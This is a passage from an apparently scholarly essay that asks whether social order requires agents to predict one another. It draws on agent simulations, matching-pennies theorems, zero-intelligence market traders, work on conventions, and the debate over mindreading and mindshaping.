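### From pairs to crowds

Two agents who always meet each other soon build up a history, but in a crowd, an agent mostly meets others who have never seen it before. Dittrich and colleagues simulated this by repeatedly picking one agent at random to respond to the sign of another. The agents couldn't recognize individuals, which is also true in some naming games where language models settle on a shared label. The researchers varied how agents worked out what others expected of them. The results below are for agents who only tried to meet expectations.

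| Basis for estimating what others expect | Result as the group grew |
|---|---|
| The agent's own past responses | Order faded |
| Others' responses to the agent's own signs | Almost perfect order in groups of fewer than ten, then a decline |
| Others' responses, including those to third parties that the agent had watched | Complete order at every size tested |

An agent's own past is a poor guide in a crowd because the strangers it meets weren't there. Others' responses are a better guide, but an agent that learns only from its own encounters will sometimes face a sign it has never used, and so has never seen anyone answer. Letting three randomly chosen bystanders watch each encounter solved this problem because agents could also learn from responses to signs that others used.

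Even when agents watched others, order still collapsed in large groups if the agents gave making replies predictable half or all of the weight, the two settings tested. Dittrich and colleagues can't fully explain this and warn against treating it as a general result until they have tried other models of memory and certainty.

They compare the successful strategy to learned imitation, and the comparison seems right. An agent that is trying to meet expectations will tend to respond to a 5 with whatever it has seen others show in response to a 5. In one group of ten agents with ten signs, the agents began as strangers but became nearly identical, all using only signs 1, 5 and 6 and responding to them in the same way.

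Lasarczyk and Kron asked whether it would help if agents met some others more often than the rest. They placed between 64 and 512 agents on a circle, gave them 50 signs, and had two bystanders watch each encounter. Agents met their neighbours in the regular arrangement and anybody in the random one. In the third, a small-world network, they mostly met neighbours but occasionally met somebody far away. Each agent took part in an average of 5,000 encounters, and they ran each combination of size and arrangement 30 times.

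When agents met at random, order emerged slowly in groups of 128 and not at all in the largest groups. Regular and small-world networks produced order at every size, though less of it as the groups grew, and the small-world networks did best. Lasarczyk and Kron explain that neighbours have met many of the same agents and so come to expect the same things. An agent who occasionally meets a distant stranger also learns from it, and the agent's neighbours pick up some of this from its behaviour.

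These agents gave equal weight to both aims, a mixture that had failed in the large random crowds of the 2003 model. This suggests that who meets whom can make up for a poor way of choosing, although the newer model also stored memories differently. Lasarczyk and Kron also suggest that evolution may have favoured small-world societies for this reason, but this is a guess, since nothing in their simulation reproduces or dies out.

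### Does order need expectations?

The simulations can't show that order requires mutual predictability, because they partly measure order as predictability. One of the 2003 scores measures how certain the agents are about their own choices. Another measures how well an outside player who can inspect every agent's memory could guess a randomly chosen agent's response to a given sign, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (always right). Lasarczyk and Kron also score certainty, but they give extra credit to groups that keep more signs in use.

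Dittrich and colleagues also count how many different signs the agents use in 50 moves, which doesn't depend on how well anyone can predict. But this measure of order is imperfect too, because two agents who always chose between the same two signs by tossing a coin would score very well on it.

The agents also weren't complete strangers, because they recognized the same signs, took turns, never misread a number and chose by the same kind of rule. Parsons could fairly say that they had the beginnings of a common culture before the first move. Dittrich and colleagues also point out that Luhmann never explains how a person chooses among the possible actions. In their pairs, how much chance influenced that choice mattered more than anything else. And because no combination of signs was more rewarding than another, no agent could exploit a partner, so these results are little help in understanding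 cooperation.

In *Anticipatory Systems and the Processing of Meaning*, Leydesdorff (2005) objects that models of this kind, including the 2003 one, treat communication as a way for agents to improve their performance, such as their chances of survival. That doesn't fit the 2003 model, in which nothing affects an agent's survival. He also objects that such models leave out the meaning of communication. This objection is fairer, and Dittrich and colleagues admit that their agents don't communicate in Luhmann's full sense.

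Leydesdorff's simulations start from an equation for growth, x(t) = a · x(t−1) · (1 − x(t−1)), in which a population's previous size limits its next size. When a is 3.1, the population ends up swinging between about 0.56 and 0.76. If its present size limits growth instead, so that the last term becomes 1 − x(t), the population settles at about 0.68. Leydesdorff interprets this change as anticipation. The result does show that prompt feedback can steady a system, but the agents in this first version don't respond to one another, so we can learn little from it about strangers.

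One of the 2003 crowds looks more like evidence against the strict claim that there is no order without mutual prediction. Its 20 agents sought only predictable replies. Each ended up showing a single sign whatever it saw, and the group used 15 of the 64 available signs. Every agent was completely certain what to do, but an agent meeting an anonymous member of the crowd could predict little about which sign would come next, and the outside player's score was only 0.39. The pattern was about as stable as possible, though the order was limited because the agents had stopped responding to one another.

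## Can order exist among agents who cannot predict one another?

A better test of the necessity claim than the crowd of agents with one sign each would be a group whose members respond to one another and keep up a pattern without being able to foresee what the others will do. Economists have described games and markets that seem to fit, and some psychologists and philosophers have made a similar case about language.

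### Predictions that defeat themselves

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) prove that in some games perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other, however long they play. Their example is matching pennies, in which A and B simultaneously turn a coin each to heads or tails. If the coins match, B buys A a prize. Otherwise, A buys B one.

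If the prize is always a dollar, the only equilibrium is for each player to pick heads or tails at random with equal probability. Neither can predict the other's next move, but each can easily predict the odds, which Foster and Young count as a good prediction. They then vary the prizes.

| | B plays heads | B plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| A plays heads | B buys A an ice cream | A buys B a coke |
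| A plays tails | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milkshake |

Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize. They play once a day, and for ten days B has alternated between tails and heads, ending on heads. A predicts tails and so plays tails, hoping to match. But if B is good at predicting A, she foresees this and plays heads, and A's prediction turns out wrong because he acted on it.

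Any confident prediction has the same problem. If B can tell which side A will play, she will play the other, and if A can tell that, he will switch. Both can predict well only if at least one chooses at random and the other roughly knows the odds.

A rational player has no reason to choose at random unless heads and tails are worth the same to her. Suppose B values a coke at 2, a bag of chips at 1, and having to buy anything at −1. If she thinks A will play heads with probability q, heads is worth 1 − 2q and tails is worth 3q − 1. These are equal only when q is exactly 0.4. If q is 0.41, tails is worth 0.23 and heads 0.18, so she plays tails for certain, and if q is 0.39 she plays heads.

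Her forecast is almost certain to miss the exact number. It depends only on her initial beliefs and on how the game has gone so far, and ten days of play can go in only about a million ways, so she has at most about a million possible forecasts. Her tastes could be any numbers within some range, and the probability that they exactly fit one of those forecasts is zero. The same is true on every later day, so on any given day at least one player is predicting badly.

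Foster and Young take this argument from the economist James Jordan. It assumes that the players care only about today's prize. Players who plan ahead have more options. For example, they could make today's move depend on yesterday's, and so become predictable without choosing at random. Foster and Young's main contribution is to show that planning ahead doesn't help.

1. Suppose both players predict well for a long stretch. Their interests are almost exactly opposed, so whatever one expects to win, the other expects to lose. Each can also roughly break even by tossing a fair coin. Neither can therefore expect to do much better than break even.
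2. If A were nearly certain to play heads on some day, B would foresee it, play tails and expect a clear win. That contradicts the first step, so both players must be choosing at random throughout the stretch.
3. They would choose at random only if their options were worth exactly the same to them, and with privately drawn tastes the probability of this is zero.

The theorem covers two-player games with a finite number of actions and opposed interests, in which every equilibrium requires each player to use every action some of the time. Before play begins, small random amounts change the payoffs once, and each player learns only their own changes. The players can be arbitrarily patient, as long as they value the future slightly less than the present, and can use any learning rule based on the actions they have seen. At least one of them will then almost certainly never learn to predict the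 other. Foster and Young's standard for prediction allows occasional bad forecasts, but the average squared gap between that player's forecasts and the opponent's true odds still does not shrink to zero.

The drivers on the narrow road do not have this problem. If A predicts that B will keep left, A keeps left, and a B who foresees this keeps left too, so the prediction comes true. Foster and Young extend a weaker result to every finite game, but only by allowing the random changes to the payoffs to be arbitrarily large. A very unusual draw could then turn the driving game into something like matching pennies. The theorem is a serious obstacle to mutual prediction between opponents but only a minor concern for people who want to coordinate.

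Foster and Young point out that an observer may still see regular averages. In fictitious play, each player uses the other's past frequencies as a forecast, and in matching pennies the long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium. An observer could publish accurate yearly statistics about A and B while A kept forecasting a 52 per cent chance of heads on days when B was certain to play tails.

This pattern lasts without mutual prediction, although it is only the lowest rung of the ladder of predictability. It also depends on both players following the rules. A and B turn their coins at the same moment, and the loser buys the prize. They can't predict each other's next move, but they rely on each other to pay, and A would soon stop playing if B stopped paying for ice creams.

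### A grain of truth

Eight years earlier, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had reached a much more hopeful result. As Foster and Young describe it, each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies and updates them by Bayes's rule. If these beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are really using, the players will learn to predict one another.

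Suppose two drivers meet every morning. Each thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the other always keeps left, and a 99 per cent chance that the other tosses a fair coin each day. On the first morning, each forecasts left with a probability of 50.5 per cent, which is just enough to make keeping left the better choice. Both therefore keep left that day and every day after. By the eleventh morning, each puts the probability that the other always keeps left at about 91 per cent. Their initial beliefs about each other were poor, but gave some probability to how the other would actually drive.

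The economist John Nachbar objected that this condition may be very hard to meet in games like matching pennies. Suppose A and B each believe that the other is tossing a coin with some fixed but unknown bias. As each learns more, the best reply is to play heads on some days and tails on others, without randomizing. Neither is tossing a coin with a fixed bias, so neither considered what the other is actually doing. A player could consider more possibilities, but the opponent's best replies would change as well.

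The two theorems are compatible. Kalai and Lehrer show that a grain of truth is enough for learning, so the players in Foster and Young's games, who fail to learn, can't have had one. The condition holds when people who act on their forecasts still behave in ways that others thought possible. Drivers usually meet it, unlike opponents in matching pennies.

### Traders who bid at random

Markets also contain conflicts of interest, since every buyer wants a low price and every seller a high one. In 1989, Shyam Sunder was teaching a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that the students first traded with each other by keyboard, and that prices soon settled near the level economic theory predicts. The students then wrote programs to trade for them and asked Sunder to enter one of his own. He and Dan Gode wrote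 a single line of code. It set a seller's asking price at random between the seller's cost and $200, and a buyer's bid at random between zero and the item's value to the buyer.

The programs had no memory and didn't learn or forecast anything. They traded in a double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade happens whenever a bid meets an asking price. Sunder found that the random programs achieved about 99 per cent of the possible gains from trade, almost the same as the students. He and Gode spent months looking for an error in their software and found many bugs, but none that changed the result.

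A small market shows why the random programs do well. Suppose one buyer values an item at 100 and another at 60, while one seller can supply it at a cost of 40 and another at 80. The best outcome is a single trade between the high-value buyer and the low-cost seller, which creates a gain of 60. If the high-value buyer instead buys from the high-cost seller, and the low-value buyer from the low-cost seller, each trade creates a gain of only 20. The total gain is then 40, which makes the market 67 per cent efficient. But a program that bids at random up to 100 will outbid one that bids at random up to 60 about 70 per cent of the time. Because the auction gives priority to the highest bid, it favours the better match even though the programs bid at random.

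Gode and Sunder (1993) conclude in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* that a double auction is efficient largely because of its structure, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence. They also tested programs that could trade at a loss. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that these captured no more than about 90 per cent of the possible gains and that their prices did not converge. Even programs that refuse losses don't always reach 99 per cent. In Sunder's mathematical model of a very simple market, their efficiency is about 80 per cent in the worst case, when there are unlimited traders who ideally wouldn't trade.

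Critics have attacked both the result about prices and its explanation. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, report that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the random programs and 1.70 for people. They ask whether we would say a wheat market had settled down if its first three trades were at $624, $371 and $736, its last was near the theoretical price, and much the same happened every day. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, found that the programs' average price can be far from the theoretical one when supply and demand are asymmetric.

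Gjerstad and Shachat also object that refusing to trade at a loss, which Gode and Sunder had called a budget constraint, is not a market rule. A buyer may have far more money than an item is worth to her. To stop her from overpaying, the organizers would have to find out what she thinks it is worth and confiscate the rest of her money. Gjerstad and Shachat argue that the constraint describes a sensible trader, so the traders' good sense deserves some of the credit for the efficiency.

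The critics seem to be right, but a trader doesn't need to forecast anything to refuse a loss. A buyer only has to know what the item is worth to her and see the price. The criticism shows that the random traders are more rational than their nickname, "zero-intelligence", suggests, but they still cannot predict one another.

Steady prices may require some prediction. Gjerstad and Shachat describe programs that estimate, from earlier bids and trades, how likely the market is to accept a given price, and choose the price with the highest expected profit. The standard deviation of the programs' prices was 1.74, close to the figure for people. The programs forecast the market's response but need no information about any particular trader.

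The auction also prevents anyone from taking the goods and refusing to pay, which real traders have to worry about. Bill and Rose faced this problem when they thought about exchanging caps. Suppose a third person agrees to swap the caps if both people hand theirs in, and otherwise to return any cap he receives. If Rose hands hers in, Bill gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by keeping his cap. If she doesn't, he gets 1 either way. He can't lose by handing in his cap, so he doesn't need to predict what Rose will do.

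### Small samples and short memories

Peyton Young, who proved the theorem with Foster, also devised a model in which conventions form among people who know very little. Each player looks at a small random sample of recent plays and chooses the best reply to it, but occasionally makes a mistake.

Suppose every driver asks which side drivers kept to in five recent meetings, then keeps to the more common one. At first the answers are mixed. Then, by chance, a few more drivers keep left than right, so more of the next drivers hear that left was more common, and eventually everybody keeps left. Nobody has planned this or thought about what the other drivers expect.

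Mistakes can affect which convention lasts. In the stag hunt, a hunter should go after stag only if the other is more than 75 per cent likely to join in, so a hunter who judges by a sample of five past hunts needs at least four of them to have been for stag. When everyone is hunting stag, two mistaken hare hunts in a sample are enough to make someone switch to hare, but once everyone is hunting hare, it takes four mistaken stag hunts to make someone switch back. Over a long period, such a group will tend to hunt hare more often than stag, although both hunters would be better off hunting stag.

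Young's model, like Binmore's argument, counts against the view that a convention requires common knowledge. But its players still predict, since each treats a handful of past plays as a forecast of the next one.

Barr (2004), in *Establishing conventional communication systems*, simulated agents that had to agree on four signs for four meanings, which can be paired in 24 ways. In each round, agents met in pairs. One turned a meaning into a sign, the other turned the sign back into a meaning, and both learned only whether the two meanings matched. The agents couldn't tell their partners apart, and they had no representation of what others believed or of the community they belonged to. They only adjusted their own signs after each success or failure.

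Some of Barr's agents were small neural networks that strengthened a link between a sign and a meaning when it worked and weakened it when it failed. At the settings Barr found best, every population of these agents came to use a single system. A population of 10,000 took 178 rounds on average, only 86 more than a population of 100. In 178 rounds, no agent in the larger population could have met more than 2 per cent of the others.

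Other agents followed a simpler rule. An agent kept its signs after a success. After a failure, it sometimes swapped the failed sign with its least reliable one, and it was more likely to do so if the failed sign had a poor record. In groups of 100, these agents agreed fastest when they remembered only two earlier uses of each sign. When they remembered more than ten, they never fully agreed within the 10,000 rounds that Barr allowed. He suggests that old encounters become misleading because the whole group keeps changing.

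These simpler agents failed to agree when they met at random in populations of 1,000 or more, but did much better when they mostly met their neighbours. With about nine neighbours each, 85 per cent of populations of 1,000 settled on one system, in an average of 280 rounds. With 27 neighbours, only 44 per cent did. The networks, by contrast, did better with more neighbours. Populations that didn't agree on a single system still formed local dialects, and neighbouring dialects tended to be similar.

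Barr's agents are "egocentric", as people sometimes are. He cites experiments in which listeners, working out what a speaker meant, considered objects they knew the speaker was unaware of. If people understood each other only by keeping track of what they both knew, such lapses should cause constant confusion. Barr argues that they don't because most of a community already uses words in the same way, so an egocentric guess is usually right.

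The agents had important help. Barr gave them all the same four signs, four meanings and way of learning, along with a reliable signal of whether they had succeeded. Dittrich and colleagues' agents had no such signal, and in their crowds, order faded when agents relied on their own past responses. The models differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that prompt feedback can make up for a lack of prediction. Human languages, by contrast, are open-ended, as Barr acknowledges, and speakers often don't find out that a listener has misunderstood them.

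### Copying what others do

Ruth Millikan, one of Lewis's critics, thinks that conventions need even less than this. In *Language Conventions Made Simple*, she defines a convention as a pattern that people reproduce partly because of the weight of precedent, rather than because it works better than the alternatives. *Convention for One* (2026) illustrates the difference with two habits that children might pick up from a parent. Children are following a convention if they say "gesundheit" when someone sneezes because their parent does, but not if they slice bread with a knife because it cuts better than a fork.

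Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, describes how far Millikan's account departs from Lewis's. On her account, people can follow a convention without expecting anything of one another, knowing one another's intentions or understanding what the convention is for, and not everyone has to comply.

Millikan's example of the flag on an American mailbox shows that copying can coordinate people, which the sneeze example doesn't, because little depends on what people say after a sneeze. People raise the flag when they have left a letter inside, and the mail carrier stops when he sees it. A household could raise the flag because the neighbours do, and a new carrier could stop at raised flags because his predecessor did. The letters would be collected even if the household and the carrier had never thought about each other, and each habit would persist because the other makes it worthwhile.

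People who copy a pattern still have to interpret the precedent the same way, as Lewis's callers did. A child who sees a neighbour raise the mailbox flag on a sunny Tuesday must learn that the flag signals a letter to collect, whatever the weather. The child will soon find out, because letters left without a raised flag stay in the box.

Habits can even replace prediction within one person. *Convention for One* describes Tori, who has to feed her cats once a day and can't always remember whether she has done it. She decides always to feed them just before bed, so she never has to work out what she did earlier. The morning would have worked just as well. Two people who shared the cats could divide the work by habit too, with one always feeding them on weekdays and the other at weekends. They could do this for years without thinking about each other, but the cats might go unfed if one of them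 went into hospital.

Some animals may communicate without working out each other's intentions. Armstrong (2021), in *Communication before communicative intentions*, argues that vervet monkeys exchange information through alarm calls even though they cannot recognize that a caller intends to inform them. But he also thinks that animals like these adjust their actions to the good and bad results they expect. The monkeys are therefore better evidence that communication doesn't require mindreading than that it doesn't require prediction.

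### Mistakes that help

Unpredictable behaviour can sometimes help a group coordinate. *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis, 2017) describes a colouring game played by 4,000 people in 230 networks of 20 positions each. Players had to choose colours that differed from their neighbours', and could see only those neighbours' colours. In some networks, bots filled three of the positions. Bots that occupied central positions and occasionally chose a colour at random reduced the median time to a solution by 55.6 per cent.

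A smaller version of the game shows how a random choice can help. Four people, Ann, Ben, Cat and Dan, stand in a line and must each choose red or blue. Their colours are red, blue, blue and red, so Ben and Cat clash. If Ben switches to red, he will clash with Ann instead, so he gains nothing. Cat has the same problem with Dan, so sensible players may stay stuck. But if Ben switches at random anyway, Ann can end the new clash by switching to blue. The line is then blue, red, blue and red, and no neighbours clash.

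The group got unstuck because Ben made a move that looked pointless and Ann responded well to it. She didn't need to foresee his move, because she could see his colour and change her own in time. The same was true of the people in the experiment. Nobody had to commit to a colour in advance, everyone knew from the rules what counted as a clash, and a bad choice wasted only a few seconds. Random moves would be much less helpful on the road, where a driver who changed sides could cause a crash before others had time to respond.

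### What is left of the necessity claim

Barr's simulation refutes the strict claim that there is no social order without mutual prediction. His agents respond to one another and settle into a lasting pattern without making any predictions. Each agent's behaviour does become easy to predict once they all use the same signs, but this predictability results from the order and can't have produced it.

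The flexibility version also needs to be weaker, because Barr's agents started a pattern from nothing, and changing an existing one is harder for them. Once they all agree, they have no failures to prompt them to try another system, even a better one. If a change in their surroundings made the old signs fail, they would probably start searching again, though Barr didn't test this.

They would have to search by trial and error, and prediction still has an advantage there. Misunderstanding a sign does almost no harm, so Barr's agents can go through dozens of rounds of confusion. Drivers who tried to change sides this way would crash, so they need to understand one another well enough to switch together. The flexibility version therefore still holds where mistakes are too harmful to repeat, or where people get too few chances to learn from them. The cost version also holds, since every group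 that managed without prediction relied on something else, such as an auctioneer's rules or constant feedback.

These cases leave cooperation largely untested. Barr's agents and the players of the colouring game all wanted the same result, and the random traders had no way to cheat. The players of matching pennies had opposed interests, and they never learned to predict each other. People who could gain by exploiting one another still need either a good idea of how the others will respond or someone to enforce the deal. Enforcement reduces the need to predict but doesn't remove it. Rose no longer has to predict what Bill will do, but she won't give her cap to the person holding the caps unless she expects to get one back.

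## Do people coordinate by reading minds or by becoming alike?

Barr's agents built a shared language without considering one another's minds, but people may do it differently. They might coordinate by mindreading, working out what others believe and want. Or they might coordinate by what philosophers call mindshaping, making one another alike through imitation, teaching and norms so that there is less to work out. Experiments on coordination offer some support for both.

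### Matching a stranger

In 1994, the economists Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden asked two groups of people to write down things such as a year or a flower. People in one group could write whatever they liked, while each person in the other tried to give the same answer as a partner they couldn't talk to. The first group's choices of year varied widely, but most people in the second group wrote down the current year.

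A woman born in 1971 might well pick 1971 if nothing depends on her answer. If she wants to match a stranger, her birth year is a bad choice even if it comes to mind first, because the stranger has no reason to think of it. People in the second group seem to have set aside what stood out to them personally and looked for something that would stand out to anyone. This takes some thought about other minds but no information about the particular partner. It works only because both people use the same calendar.

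In 2014, the psychologist Kyle Thomas and colleagues tested whether what people know about each other's knowledge affects how they coordinate. Participants played merchants who could work alone for a safe profit or attempt a joint venture, which paid more but only if their partner attempted it too. Some learned of the opportunity privately, some also learned that their partner knew about it, and others learned of it through a public announcement. Participants attempted the joint venture least often when their knowledge was private and most often after the announcement. This fits the arithmetic of the stag hunt, since an announcement gives each person more reason to expect the other to take part, but it doesn't prove that coordination requires common knowledge.

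People can also make themselves easier to predict, which leaves a partner with less to work out. In 2011, the psychologist Cordula Vesper and colleagues asked pairs of people to press a key at the same moment. Their timing varied less when they had to match a partner than when they acted alone, and steadier timing went with better matching.

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel studied what happens when people stop being predictable. He had students deliberately break everyday expectations, for example by behaving like lodgers in their own homes. Their families were bewildered and often angry, and demanded an explanation. These "breaching" exercises are good evidence that people rely on expectations they have never put into words, and that they hold others responsible for meeting them. But the exercises don't show how much of social order depends on those expectations, because Garfinkel had no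 comparison group, the students reported on their own families, and the families presumably stayed together despite being upset.

### From one partner to a community

In 2015, Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli paired people with a series of partners and had each pair try to agree on a name for a picture. Players who might meet anyone in the population settled on a single name, while those who met only a few fixed neighbours tended to settle on rival local names. Players couldn't recognize their partners, so they couldn't treat one differently from another.

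Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2022) studied what people carry over from one known partner to the next in *From Partners to Populations*. They used a game in which a speaker describes one of several odd shapes so that a listener can pick it out. The first description might be "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand". After three to six repetitions, a pair may shorten it to "martini", which often means nothing to someone who missed the start of the conversation. In an earlier experiment, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark replaced the listener after six rounds. Speakers went back to long descriptions, then built up new short names with the new partner.

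Hawkins and colleagues recruited 92 people online and put them into 23 groups of four. Each person played with the other three in turn. Each pair described the same four shapes four times, swapping roles after each round, and players saw an avatar identifying their current partner. After every attempt, both players saw whether it had worked, and they earned a bonus if it had.

Descriptions became shorter as speakers kept playing with the same partner and longer again when a new partner arrived. But speakers' first descriptions were shorter with each new partner. Members of a group who were not currently playing together also increasingly used the same words.

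Hawkins and colleagues think that people keep two kinds of expectation, one about how a particular partner uses words and another about how the community does. Success with one partner should change expectations about the community only gradually, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose Ann has no idea what share of people will understand "martini", so she considers every share from none to all equally likely. Her estimate of the chance that a stranger will understand it starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 if her first partner understands it, and reaches 4/5 after three successes. It therefore makes sense for her to be cautious about using the word with her second partner and less cautious with later ones.

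The researchers also simulated groups of agents with only one of the two kinds of expectation. Agents who kept a single vocabulary for everyone brought old habits to new partners, and agreement within pairs dropped from 99 to 85 per cent. Agents who started afresh with each partner never developed a vocabulary for the whole group. Only agents with both kinds could adapt to a new partner and still move towards a common vocabulary, as people did.

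Some of the improvement could have come from practice at describing odd shapes. But different groups settled on different descriptions, and practice alone wouldn't explain why members of the same group came to use the same words. Two descriptions counted as a match if they shared even one important word, but stricter measures gave similar results.

Barr's agents could not tell their partners apart, so they had no use for this kind of caution. The philosopher Donald Davidson went to the other extreme, holding that understanding depends so much on the agreements people reach during a conversation that "there is no such thing as a language". The groups of four fall in between. Their members adjusted to one person at a time, but as the adjustments added up, their words became more alike, although no one had set out to do this. To adjust, they had to remember what each partner had understood,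 but they didn't necessarily have to work out what the partner believed.

### Too many possible minds

It is hard to work out what people believe from what they do, because a belief affects someone's actions only in combination with the rest of what they believe and want. This is known as the holism problem. Suppose Bill takes an umbrella to work. The natural explanation is that he expects rain and wants to stay dry, but he would do the same if he expected sunshine and wanted shade, or if he expected rain, enjoyed getting wet and had promised to lend the umbrella to Rose. We can keep almost any guess about what he wants by changing our guess about what he believes. Watching him for longer rules out some combinations but leaves endlessly many others.

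Zawidzki (2026), in *What Is Mindshaping?*, doubts that any standard theory of mindreading can solve this problem. According to one, people apply an informal theory of how minds work, but that informal theory would allow all three explanations of the umbrella. According to another, people use their own minds as a model and imagine themselves in the other person's place. That works well if the other person is similar in the ways that matter, but Huebner points out in *Mindshaping*, his review of Zawidzki's 2013 book, that it would be unwise to assume other people have beliefs and desires like ours without some reason to think so.

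Beliefs also depend on how people think of things. Sally may believe that Cicero was tall but not that Tully was, because she doesn't know that Cicero and Tully were the same man. Zawidzki thinks nobody has fully mastered mindreading until they can keep track of such differences, so a mindreader has even more possibilities to consider.

### Making people easier to read

Zawidzki argues that people have mostly solved the problem of coordination before they begin to interpret each other. The philosopher Matteo Mameli coined the word "mindshaping" in 2001 for cases in which an expectation about someone's mind helps to make itself true. Huebner describes one of Mameli's examples, in which adults expect girls to have certain emotions and keep them away from toys and games meant for boys. The girls therefore have different experiences, come to see themselves differently, and may end up behaving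 as the adults expected.

Zawidzki built this into a general account of how human beings coordinate. He emphasizes four processes.

- Children imitate others in fine detail.
- Adults teach them.
- Communities have norms, which people learn and enforce.
- People tell stories about who they are and then try to live up to them. A man who calls himself a loyal friend has a reason to turn up when he says he will, and his friends can predict that he will come.

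People shaped in the same way tend to find the same facts relevant and prefer the same outcomes. Someone working out why Bill is carrying an umbrella can therefore ignore most possible explanations, since the people she meets mostly carry umbrellas to keep off the rain. On this view, human beings became good at predicting each other mainly because this shared shaping made them more predictable.

The interpreter may need only modest skills. Huebner reports evidence that young infants treat hands, boxes and teddy bears as if they had goals, and expect them to take the most efficient route to those goals. This expectation is enough to predict behaviour when the goal is obvious, as when somebody reaches for a cup. It is much less useful for predicting how a person's beliefs about democracy will affect what she does. Zawidzki thinks shaping compensates for this limit by tying people's beliefs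 more closely to their visible behaviour.

In Cognition and Culture's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?*, the philosopher Pierre Jacob connects mindshaping with Quine's comparison of people who grow up with the same language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants. The bushes have the same outline, but the twigs and branches inside differ. If that is right, people can coordinate while remaining very different inside, as long as others need to predict only their outward behavior. The differences would matter in situations that nobody had prepared them for, such as a fire, where two colleagues who have always behaved identically in meetings may act very differently.

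Zawidzki argues that Lewis's theory of convention can't explain coordination because of the holism problem. This seems too strong, since Lewis allowed that people can form expectations from precedent as well as by replicating one another's reasoning. Mindshaping is more useful as a supplement to Lewis's theory, because people who have been shaped alike are more likely to interpret a precedent the same way.

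The main challenge to mindshaping, according to Zawidzki, is that it seems to depend on mindreading. If people shape each other to meet each other's expectations, they seem to need some reliable way of knowing what those expectations are. Parsons faced a similar objection when he explained stable interaction by a shared culture. Imitation and rewards may avoid this problem, because neither requires much insight into another mind. Huebner notes that other primates police their social hierarchies, and that many animals adjust their behaviour to rewards and punishments. If an older monkey bites a young one for taking food out of turn, the young one can learn to wait without considering what the older one believes.

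Huebner thinks the core of the hypothesis is probably true, but he finds many of Zawidzki's arguments hard to assess as claims about causes. He sees more continuity between humans and other animals, and suspects that language and some form of culture came before the more sophisticated kinds of mindshaping. He is also uneasy that Zawidzki explains stable cooperation partly by group selection, in which groups of cooperators outlast other groups. Making people alike doesn't by itself make them cooperate, so the account does need something besides mindshaping to explain cooperation.

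### A belief without a proof

Jacob questions whether mindreading was ever as hard as Zawidzki says. His example is a well-known test for young children. A puppet called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, another puppet, Anne, moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. The expected answer is the basket, because Sally still believes the marble is there.

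Zawidzki points out that this answer could be wrong in countless ways. Somebody might have told Sally about the move, for example. He suggests that a child who had mastered the concept of belief would hesitate, and perhaps look for more evidence. Jacob disagrees, using the philosopher Tyler Burge's distinction between having reasons for a belief and being entitled to it. A woman who sees a red cup is entitled to believe it is there if her eyesight is reliable, even if she has never thought about her eyesight and couldn't defend it to a sceptic. Likewise, a child may be entitled to think that Sally will look in the basket without having ruled out every other possibility.

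Jacob is surely right that neither people nor scientists need to eliminate all the alternatives. But his comparison with eyesight works only if children's first guesses about other minds are usually correct. Zawidzki could accept everything Jacob says about entitlement and reply that mindshaping explains why the guesses are reliable. Jacob's argument is a stronger objection to the claim that mindreading is impossible without mindshaping than to the claim that mindshaping improves it.

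### What shaping would have to achieve

Zawidzki claims that shaping makes mindreading tractable, which roughly means that the time it takes doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, illustrate this with a calculation in which each step takes a hundredth of a millisecond. If a problem of size n takes n² steps, a problem of size 50 takes 25 milliseconds. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, a problem of size 20 takes about ten seconds and one of size 50 takes more than 350 years. People usually understand each other within seconds, so a theory that requires the second kind of calculation can't fully explain how they do it.

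To examine Zawidzki's claim, Zeppi and Blokpoel modeled a simple kind of mindreading, inferring a person's goals from his actions. The observer knows how likely people with various goals are to take various actions, and looks for the most probable set of goals given the actions she has seen. Blokpoel and others had already established which restrictions make this inference tractable. Zeppi and Blokpoel asked which of these restrictions mindshaping could supply.

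An observer watches a man in his kitchen and wants to know what he is cooking and for whom. Each of these two goals has several possible values, such as soup or curry for the dish. She also sees him take several actions, each one of several he could have taken. The actions may be more or less ambiguous.

| What the model restricts | Is inferring goals tractable? |
|---|---|
| Number of actions seen, possible actions and number of goals | No |
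| Number of actions seen, possible actions and possible values of each goal | No |
| Number of goals and possible values of each goal | Yes |
| Ambiguity and possible values of each goal | Yes |

Limiting only the number of goals, or only the number of values each can take, may not be enough. If the man has ten goals at once, with four possible values each, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or just over a million. Two goals with a thousand possible values each also give a million. With two goals and four values each, there are only 16 combinations, and the observer can consider them all.

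Mindshaping could plausibly produce several of the restrictions. Teaching and imitation can narrow the range of people's actions and make the purpose of each action clearer. Habit and custom may lead people to pursue fewer goals at once. But both combinations that work also restrict the possible values of each goal, and Zeppi and Blokpoel found no known mindshaping process that does this. Even if people have all their intentions in common, the number of those intentions may still be enormous.

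This leaves a gap in Zawidzki's account, though it may not be fatal. Social roles might help to fill it, since a waiter approaching a table usually wants one of only a few things. But the observer would still have to know that the waiter's role was relevant, and not his bad knee or his plans for the evening. Zeppi and Blokpoel acknowledge that picking out what is relevant is a notoriously hard problem. Their results also cover only one model of one kind of mindreading, and they concern the hardest cases the model allows, which people may rarely face. Still, the analysis gives good reason to doubt that every increase in similarity will make people easier to understand.

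### Agreeing on what others think

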